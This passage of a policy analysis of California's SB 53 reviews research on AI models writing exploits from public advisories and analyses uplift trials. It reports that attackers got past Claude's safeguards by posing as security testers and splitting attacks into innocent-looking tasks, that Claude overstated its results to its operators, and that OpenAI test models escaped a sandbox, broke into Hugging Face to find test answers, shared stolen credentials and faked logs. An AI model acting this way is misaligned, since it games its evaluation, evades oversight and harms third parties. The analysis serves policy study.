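It would also have to show that the published version worked. Condon and colleagues report that researchers widely copied the first supposed React2Shell exploit, even though it never touched the vulnerable code. They found other repositories with confident descriptions but no working attack, many of them apparently written by AI. If a model repairs one of these programs, only the broken version was already public, so a repository's title is poor evidence that the information was public.

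If a repository containing an exploit is deleted, a model trained on it may be the last place where the code is easy to find. Suppose a researcher publishes an exploit and takes it down a day later, but a developer has already copied the page into its training data. SB 53 refers to information that "is" otherwise publicly accessible, which suggests that a page nobody can visit any longer doesn't count. This is sensible, because a model that outputs the code undoes the researcher's decision to withdraw it. In practice, other people have often made copies. React2Shell had 236 public exploits by the end of 2025, so deleting one would hardly have mattered, and nobody could have recalled EternalBlue.

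### Code that becomes public before the attack

The EternalBlue timeline also shows why the date by which information must be public matters. Suppose a model had produced an equivalent exploit on April 10, four days before the leak, and the attackers had used it in WannaCry on May 12. The code would have been secret when the model wrote it but public by the time the attack began.

If a court judges public availability as of the date of the model's output, the harm counts, even though the attackers could have downloaded the same exploit during the last four weeks of their preparations. If it uses the date of the attack, the harm doesn't count. That seems right here because a four-day head start probably made little difference, but it would seem wrong if the model had given the attackers the exploit a year early and they had spent that year building a worm around it. The requirement that the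 developer "materially contribute" to the harm works better than the exclusion in both cases, because it lets a court consider how much the head start helped.

For an incident report, the developer should not go by what is public when the report is due. A worm delivers its exploit to every computer it attacks, and researchers usually analyze it and publish their findings within days. An exploit that was secret before the attack may therefore be public by the end of California's 15-day reporting period. A developer that used the later date could then cite information published because of the attack to argue that its model had provided only public information.

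Even specialists can find it difficult to establish these dates. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. After they corrected this, the median delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its first recorded public exploit was 610 days, but they warn that their data contain no dated record of exploits published earlier elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, so a developer claiming the exclusion might have to find an earlier copy, or the attorney general might have to show that none existed.

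## When only the advisory is public: models that write the exploit

EternalBlue was a finished tool that anyone could download. For most flaws, the public gets only a catalogue entry, an advisory and a patch, and somebody still has to write the exploit. If a model writes it, the model's developer cannot cite an earlier public copy. To claim SB 53's exclusion, the developer would have to argue that the published material already contained the same information "in a substantially similar form".

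### The 2024 experiment

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, and rebuilt the vulnerable programs in a closed test environment. They connected GPT-4 to a terminal, a web browser and a few other tools, which made it an agent, a model that can take actions and respond to the results. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) within five attempts when given the catalogue description, but only one (7 percent) without it. Nine other models and two free vulnerability scanners exploited none.

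The gap between the two percentages helps a developer who wants to claim the exclusion, because it suggests that much of GPT-4's success came from the public description. The description apparently helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw a third of the time, but it exploited only one of those flaws.

Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and the researchers could use only flaws they could reproduce. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the paper's conclusions and noted that most of the flaws were in web frameworks. The agent could also search the web, so a success doesn't prove that GPT-4 wrote the exploit itself. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised most of the flaws, since 11 of them became public after its training data ended. The agent exploited nine of those 11.

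### What newer models do with public notices

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a harder test that part of the same team built soon afterward, tested GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, all published within about six weeks of 2024. The best agent exploited 25 percent of them when given the public description and 13 percent without it. (The paper's introduction gives 13 percent for the runs with the description, which doesn't match its results section.) GPT-4's 87 percent evidently depended a good deal on which flaws were chosen.

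Newer models also need the description less. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four openly available models, using an agent that revises its own instructions after each failure. The best model exploited 45 percent of the flaws with the description and 37.5 percent without it, and one model did equally well either way. A model that succeeds nearly as often without the description gains little from it, which weakens the argument that the description is essential. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published flaws, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), though that benchmark measures finding flaws, not exploiting them.

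Scores on the largest test rose quickly. *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, and the best agents initially solved about 20 percent. By June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 percent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 84.5 percent in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But CyberGym requires only an input that triggers the flaw, which often does no more than crash the program.

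Two other projects show how cheap this early work has become. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that starts from a catalogue entry, gathers the linked material and rebuilds the vulnerable program. It reproduced about half of 841 flaws, though linked pages sometimes contain a demonstration, so public examples may have been available for some of its exploits. *PoCEvolve* (2026) worked from patches alone and produced demonstrations for 79.5 percent of a set of JavaScript flaws, at about 25 cents per flaw.

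Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the harder step from crashing a machine to controlling it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, they gave Claude Mythos Preview what an attacker would have on the day Microsoft released its patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and wrote eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model caused at least a crash with 13 of those. In a second test, it wrote eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches, though the researchers tested only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript.

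In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, to attack the whole Firefox browser. The group gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

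| Source | Flaws | What the model received | Result | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | Catalogue description | 87% exploited | $8.80 per exploit |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 | Catalogue description | Up to 25% exploited | Under $2 per attempt |
| *CyberGym* | 1,507 | Description and source code | About 20% triggered in 2025, about 85% in 2026 | Not stated |
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* | 841 | Catalogue entry and linked material | About half reproduced | About $2 and 18 minutes per success |
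| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | Advisory, and the program before and after the patch | 18 crashes, 8 complete exploits | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 | Patch and severity rating, without the advisory | 14 crashes, 8 exploits | First exploit in under an hour, all in about 12 hours |
| Ament and colleagues | 6 Firefox releases | Published fixes | All 6 compromised | About $1,000 each, in 12 to 48 hours |

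The costs exclude the researchers' preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work as a whole. The survey *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that such benchmarks don't estimate how likely real attacks are. But attackers are interested in the same shortcut. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool that analyses patches and generates exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* adds that hackers were operating the tool and had left it on an exposed server.

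### Copied exploits and new ones

A high score on known flaws doesn't show that a model wrote the exploits itself, because it may have seen them in training. OpenAI had this worry about GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that for each flaw, the model receives V8's source code and its history up to the fix.

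OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Its score fell to 39 percent, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 to 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or OpenAI may have scored them more strictly. But the lower figures are the better guide to what these models can do with a new advisory, when they can't rely on memory.

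Models can write exploits that nobody has published. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan tested two agents on a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The zero-day had no public exploit, and the agents solved most of his challenges in less than an hour.

Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often this happens with known flaws. The company gave GLM-5.3 only the advisory and patch for hundreds of flaws in browsers and operating systems, and the model caused at least a crash in more than 200 of them. For 80 percent of the working exploits it wrote, the company found no public exploit. The median cost was $25.42. Anyday supplies exploits to defenders, so it has a commercial reason to stress how many are missing from public sources, but others can easily check the claim.

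The exclusion in SB 53 depends on whether the same information is available elsewhere, not on whether the model copied it. For the remaining fifth of Anyday's exploits, a developer covered by the act could claim the exclusion even if its model had worked them out unaided. That is reasonable if the exclusion is meant to discount help that people could have found anyway, since a user gains no more from a rediscovered exploit than from a copied one.

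### Whether an exploit is an advisory in another form

A developer whose model wrote a new exploit can argue that the model had only public material to work with, so the exploit must have been implicit in that material. Xiao and colleagues themselves call a patch a "roadmap to the bug". The argument is quite good for simple flaws. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, the public description explained what an attacker could control, and the agent's attack was a single command. Many web developers could have written it from the description, so it would be a little artificial to say that the command contained important information that the description lacked.

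For most serious flaws, though, the argument is too broad. A theorem follows from its axioms, but nobody would call a list of axioms a substantially similar form of the proof. If an exploit counted as public whenever someone could derive it from public facts, the requirement of a substantially similar form would have almost no effect.

The Windows experiment is good evidence that the exploit adds something to the public material. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 received the same advisories and patches as Mythos Preview. It produced crashes for 15 of the flaws but no complete exploit, whereas Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploits. The difference can't have come from the public material, because both models had all of it.

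Some model-written exploits also use facts that no notice contained. Ament and colleagues' attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, undisclosed flaw because the published fix alone didn't get the model past the browser's protections. Astra used two zero-days during OpenAI's test on the 20 newer flaws. In such cases, the advisory lacks even the essential information.

The developer could still argue that the missing part is routine skill. But SB 53 doesn't mention skill, and it dropped the reference to an ordinary person, so the act gives a court no way to decide for whom the skill must be routine. None of this work is routine for the warehouse clerk, and it used to be slow even for specialists. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours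 to set up each of their web applications and reproduce an exploit for it.

A developer might answer that the work has since become routine, because a model that anyone can download will do it for the price of a meal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives this argument some support. It found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

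But other foundation models don't count as sources under the exclusion, and it would be strange if a developer could avoid that limit by describing another model's ability as routine skill.

The argument that an advisory is substantially similar to an exploit because a model can get from one to the other would also apply to a rumour about a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

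A better reading compares what the advisory and the exploit each let someone do without solving any further problem. The Larkspur advisory lets a hospital's administrator decide to install the patch, while the exploit lets anyone who has it take over the server. On this reading, an advisory and an exploit usually differ in form, except when the flaw is as simple as the one that took a single command to exploit. Two exploits for the same flaw could be substantially similar without sharing any code, if they work on the same versions and give the attacker the same control.

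### When somebody has published a demonstration

The model's output is closer to what is already public if a researcher has posted proof-of-concept code and the model only makes it reliable. How close depends on what the public code does.

If the public code only crashes Larkspur, most of the difficult work may remain. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this step with 898 cases in which a model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 within two hours and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on. Astra later reached 42.4 percent, according to noze. The best models still fail at this step more often than not, so it is hard to dismiss as minor finishing work, and the finished exploit probably isn't public just because the crash code is.

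Suppose instead that the public code already takes over Larkspur but fails one time in three, and the model corrects the fault. The developer's case is much better, because the method and the result were both public. The correction could still matter a great deal to the hospitals, since an exploit that fails often may crash a server and alert its administrators before the attacker gets in. But the exclusion depends on how similar the information is, not on the damage it could do, and a corrected copy of a program is about as clear an example of a substantially similar form as there could be under the act.

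The doubtful cases lie between these. The public code might work only on one old version of Larkspur, while the hospitals run five others. If adapting it means changing a few numbers, the model's program is much the same as the public one. If each newer version has a protection that the model must find a way around, the model has done much of the work of writing a new exploit. A court would need an expert witness to tell which had happened. The developer's own lawyers would need expert advice too, since they may see only that both programs mention the same CVE number.

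### From the advisory to the first public exploit

When a model can write an exploit within hours, a few days can decide whether the exploit counts as public. Suppose events at Larkspur run as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tarn publishes the advisory and the patch |
| 1 | A model writes a reliable exploit for a technician |
| 6 | The technician tells the model to attack hospitals with it and leaves it unsupervised overnight |
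| 10 | A researcher publishes the first public exploit |
| 12 | The developer discovers the incident |
| 27 | The developer's report to California is due |

The model carried out the attack alone, so on the narrow reading of the exclusion, the attack falls within the cyber clause regardless of these dates. The dates matter if the developer takes the wide reading and treats the exploit as information the model produced.

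On days 1 and 6, the public had only the advisory and the patch, so the exclusion shouldn't apply if either date is used. As with a worm, days 12 and 27 are too late to use, because the researcher may have learned how to write the exploit from the attack itself.

If the researcher publishes on day 4, the choice between day 1 and day 6 matters because the exploit was new when the model wrote it but public when the model used it. Day 1 is the better date for the exclusion, which concerns information that a model "outputs", because what the model added depends on what was public when it answered. Day 1 is also the last point at which the developer's safeguards could have refused the request. A later date would make the developer's position depend on whether someone unconnected to it published the exploit in the meantime.

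The case for day 6 is that by then anybody could have attacked the hospitals with public code. As with EternalBlue, the material contribution requirement is the better place to weigh the head start. The technician had his exploit on day 1 and needed five days to prepare. If he had waited for the researcher's version on day 4, he would have been ready on day 9.

Three days can matter much more just after an advisory than they did to the victims of EternalBlue, who were already months late with the patch. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. If Larkspur's customers update at a similar pace, many hospitals would have installed the patch between day 6 and day 9.

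If a model wrote the researcher's exploit, the wording about foundation models may keep the exploit from counting as public. Model-written exploits now cost so little that the first exploit anyone posts will often be one of them.

In real cases, the point at which a flaw becomes public can also be less clear. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users receive them, a median of 19 days earlier for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that in October 2026, details of a serious flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, leaked while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and attempted exploits surged. A developer relying on the exclusion in such a case would have to establish exactly which details had leaked by the time its model answered.

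Timing is simpler when assessing a model before release. Vendors will publish advisories throughout the model's life, many for flaws that nobody has found by release day. No public exploit for those flaws can exist on that day, so the ability to write one can't be public information then, whichever date a court would use after an attack.

### What this means for the cyber clause

Model-written exploits count against the claim that the exclusion leaves the cyber clause with nothing to cover. Even on the wide reading, a developer relying on the exclusion would need a public exploit, or something close to one, for the particular flaw its model used, and most flaws have none. As models get better at writing exploits, less of their hacking ability consists of repeating what people have already published.

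SB 53 still doesn't cover most of this help, because its cyber clause leaves out attacks that people carry out themselves. If the technician runs the attack himself on day 6, the clause doesn't apply, however original the model's work was.

The exclusion could do more damage inside a company. Developers test their models largely on what the field calls "known vulnerabilities", and whoever decides what to include in a catastrophic risk assessment could easily take that to mean public information. All 21 Windows flaws were known, and Microsoft had published an advisory for each, but the advisories did not contain the eight exploits.

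## Intrusions run by AI with publicly available tools

In two of the best-documented cases of AI hacking, much of what the models used was already public, and the models did the work of using it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

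The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. They also built software to split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own and assign them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the victims' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

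Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

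The operation relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software mostly connected these tools to Claude. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told a California Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, that the tools were ordinary and publicly available, according to CalMatters' transcript.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company published no network addresses, file signatures or other traces that outsiders could check. Some security researchers complained about this and doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic said. The percentages also measure effort, so they give little weight to approving an attack, which may be the most important decision. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that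 didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them.

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Even if the group repeated the campaign today, it would probably fall outside the law's definition of harm, for reasons unrelated to the public tools. Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage approaching $1 billion. The operators' approvals might also count as meaningful supervision, although ten minutes spent on a summary of four hours' work is limited supervision. Supervision would not have mattered under the final SB 1047, because its cyber clause did not require the model to act unsupervised.

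Suppose instead that the damage had been large enough and the operators had left Claude to work alone. The narrow reading of the public-information exclusion treats a model's attack as conduct, not information, so the free tools would make no difference. On the wide reading, the developer could point out that the tools' commands appear in public manuals. But Claude also wrote attack code tailored to the flaws it found, and no public source contained its maps of the victims' internal networks. Claude sometimes announced a critical discovery that turned out to be public information. This output best fits the exclusion, but it was useless to the attackers.

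### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. The models were taking ExploitGym, the test of turning crashes into working exploits, with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

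The models used both public and non-public means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with other agents. The agents combined the credentials with further unknown flaws to take control of servers. They also used public websites, such as sites for sharing code snippets.

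Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got it.

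The exclusion does little to help a developer whose models used unknown flaws. The exposed credentials are a closer case, because a password on a public web page is publicly accessible and an agent that posts it on a message board outputs it in the same form. If a model had only given a user the password's location, its developer could plausibly have claimed the exclusion. But the agents used the credentials to enter someone else's systems, and that use caused the harm.

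Anthropic's accidents are a better test of the exclusion because the methods were simpler. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Guru told the hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and that the organisations' names closely resembled those of the test's targets. The models got in with "very basic techniques". One of them was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

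If a frontier model had caused $1 billion of damage this way, its developer could have argued under the wide reading that everything the model did was in a textbook. The narrow reading avoids the perverse result that a developer could more easily leave an incident unreported when the model needed less skill to do the damage.

### Why California did not require a report

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He did not say which threshold he meant, but he referred to an earlier complaint by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, that the act's casualty and damage thresholds left "gaping holes". Nobody at the hearing mentioned the public-information exclusion. A spokesperson for Snow's office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not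 intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) give a fuller explanation in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the act's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, at least one injury, and nobody had reported an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably met the deception and evaluation conditions, but that the increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to show because the damage was so limited.

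The act exempts only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The evidence of deception also grew after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The main remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot," which suggests that it did.

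The public-information exclusion could have mattered to that question because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the incident demonstrated only a risk from information that was already public. It did not argue this in its two public accounts, and the unknown flaws would have made the argument weak. The officials gave the threshold as their reason, and the fact that some of the means were public apparently played no part.

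Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it could have been triggered in several ways. The attorney general opened an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

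Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds. The exclusion will matter more if the legislature lowers them, because hardly any incident now causes enough damage for a developer to need it. If the threshold were $1 million in damage, many routine intrusions with old exploits would meet it, and a developer reluctant to report one would have a reason to rely on the wide reading. Arnold and Llerena propose basing reports on whether an incident is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Under that test, an intrusion with familiar tools could be reportable because a model carried it out alone.

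### Harm in combination with other software

SB 53 has a separate exclusion for harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion depends only on how much the model contributed, so it does not matter whether the other software is public.

The exclusion partly repeats the main definition, which already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially to the deaths or damage. But it makes clear that a developer isn't responsible for everything a larger product does just because its model is one of the product's parts.

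Suppose a free scanner finds 400 unpatched copies of Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server, and a criminal breaks into them with a published exploit. If he used a model only to turn the scanner's list into a spreadsheet, the model did not materially contribute, and the exclusion applies.

Now suppose the model runs the scanner itself. It discards the false results, chooses an exploit for each server, works out why the first attempt failed and moves through the hospitals' networks overnight. The scanner alone would have produced a list and done no damage. The model's contribution is plainly material, even though anyone can download every program it used.

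A model that only starts the scanner with a standard command and passes the list to a public exploit tool is a harder case, because a short script could have done the same. The developer could argue that help so easily replaced isn't material. The state could reply that the model still did the work, just as a getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if someone else could have driven. The act doesn't define material contribution, so a court could accept either argument.

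SB 1047's final text had a similar exclusion, but it depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm. A developer could have argued that a model driving a scanner does not change the scanner's abilities. SB 53 suits this case better because it refers to the model's contribution to the harm itself.

Guru told the hearing that attackers now break an attack into steps, give the simpler ones to less capable open-weight models, and return to a frontier model to finish. Because open-weight models are also software, the frontier model's developer could argue under the combination exclusion that the open-weight model did the important work. But if the frontier model handled the steps that the weaker one could not, its contribution was probably material.

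### Labour is not information

In the 2025 campaign, the attackers already had the scanners and password crackers. They used Claude to do many hours of competent work faster than people could, on several targets at once. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, described the general effect to the hearing as the use of "familiar attack techniques at greater speed and scale", with less time, expertise and money.

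Speed, scale and persistence are not information, so it makes little sense to ask whether the persistence of 700 agents was available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Even on the narrow reading, which leaves a model's labour outside the exclusion, the clause can lead to a mistake in risk assessment. Someone who lists the tools and techniques a model used, and finds that each is public, may overlook the labour and conclude that the model added nothing.

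Compiling public information can also produce new information. Nate Gleason, who leads work on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warned the legislators that AI makes it much easier to gather public documents about how critical infrastructure works into a fairly sophisticated attack plan. Such a plan is probably not "substantially similar" to the scattered documents behind it, for the same reason that a weapon recipe differs from a pile of virology papers. But SB 53's cyber clause doesn't cover the attack if a person carries out the plan.

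### What public tools already automate

One objection is that ordinary software already does much of this work. Scanners check thousands of computers automatically, and the WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread without AI. If speed, scale and persistence were enough to make a tool catastrophic, the law would have had to deal with worms long ago. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks said at the hearing that he saw frontier AI as more of a quantitative change than a qualitative one.

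Guru gave an example that seems to support this. In July 2026, attackers broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night, and there were similar intrusions across seven states. She said there was no known use of AI and that the attackers could reach the control equipment directly from the internet. But Gleason cited an industry report on the same series of attacks that said the adversary had used frontier models to scout control systems and write exploit scripts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the attacks are weak evidence of what people can do without AI. McClellan expects it to be very difficult to tell which attacks came from a frontier model.

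The objection is sound for individual steps. A model's ability to start a scanner shouldn't be enough for a developer to cause alarm or for a state to impose duties. But unlike a worm, which follows its author's plan, Claude could read what it found on a network and choose what to try next, which used to be a skilled team's job. McClellan himself described how models can combine several minor flaws, none of which looks urgent to patch, to take over a whole system.

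How much a model adds to existing automation is a matter of degree, so it again falls under the material contribution requirement. A court can compare what the model did with what a script would have achieved. Even a change only in scale, such as attacking 300 hospitals instead of 30, could push the damage from one incident past $1 billion.

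## Trials that measure uplift over public sources

To judge how much a model contributed to an attack, a court would have to estimate what the attacker could have done without it. Researchers estimate this for groups of people by running human uplift trials. They give volunteers the same task and amount of time, and decide at random who gets a model. In the basic design, both groups can use the internet. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference in results that is too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

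In a trial on Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server, researchers might give every volunteer the public advisory and eight hours to attack an unpatched copy in a laboratory. The simplest outcome to measure is the completion rate, the share of volunteers who take over the server. Researchers also count how many steps of the attack each person finishes and how long each step takes. These measures can give different results. If the model only speeds up the early scouting, volunteers will finish more steps in less time, but the completion rate will not rise.

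Researchers can also state uplift as either a difference or a ratio. If 2 percent of volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 10 percent succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is eight percentage points, or fivefold. A ratio can make a tiny risk look alarming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

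The result also depends on what the group without the model is allowed to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries that search engines display. The group could use search engines, textbooks and databases, and could read forums but not post on them. This is close to the baseline that SB 53's exclusion implies.

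### What blurs the results

Few people succeed at a difficult attack, so a trial needs many volunteers. Researchers would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 2 to 10 percent at the usual significance level. With 30 in each group, they should expect less than one success without the model and three with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

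For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants in total, and the smallest had fewer than 20. When researchers report "no significant uplift" from a trial of that size, the true effect could still be large.

A trial can get more out of a small sample by having each person work both with and without the model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which examines whether models help software developers patch flaws, uses this design and calculates that 60 people are enough to detect a medium-sized effect. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares only one novice, equipped with an AI hacking tool, with 29 contestants from the previous year, so the novice's talent or diligence could account for any difference.

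Expert volunteers can hide uplift because they finish easy tasks without help, which leaves the model little to add. A trial that mixes them with beginners may therefore understate how much the model helps the beginners. Criminals don't volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students or professionals with quite different motives. Participants' experience with AI also affects the uplift a trial measures. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete newcomer to AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

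The model may also change while a trial is running. An interviewee designing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that the model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Volunteers in the internet-only group may secretly use AI, which makes the measured uplift too small. The result also depends on which task researchers pick, because a model that doesn't help with one way of attacking Larkspur might still help with another.

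### The biological trials

The internet-only comparison comes from research on biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main trials. One, from 2024, had 15 teams play attackers. Some teams had only the web and others also had a model, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

Later results conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of tasks done at a computer, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in the laboratory trial, which had 153 participants, 5.2 percent of novices with a model (about four people) completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet (about five people).

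The models may have explained the work well without improving anyone's manual skill. Hacking is done at a computer, so the first result is probably the better guide to what models can do for an attacker.

### Volunteers and hacking challenges

Meta ran an early cyber trial before releasing Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice system without a model, then an hour on a different system of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many of four phases each volunteer completed: scouting the network, finding a flaw, exploiting it, and gaining fuller control of the machine.

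With Llama, the novices completed 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge. Some experts said Llama suggested sensible next steps but was poor at identifying a specific exploit to try.

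Because everyone used Llama second, the novices may have improved through an hour's practice. But some sessions overlapped with participants' next meetings, which could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they could have detected only large effects. Their trial is decent evidence that Llama 3 didn't greatly improve office workers' hacking within an hour, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and the model is now very old.

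The research organisation RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants had access to several leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The participants attempted three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack.

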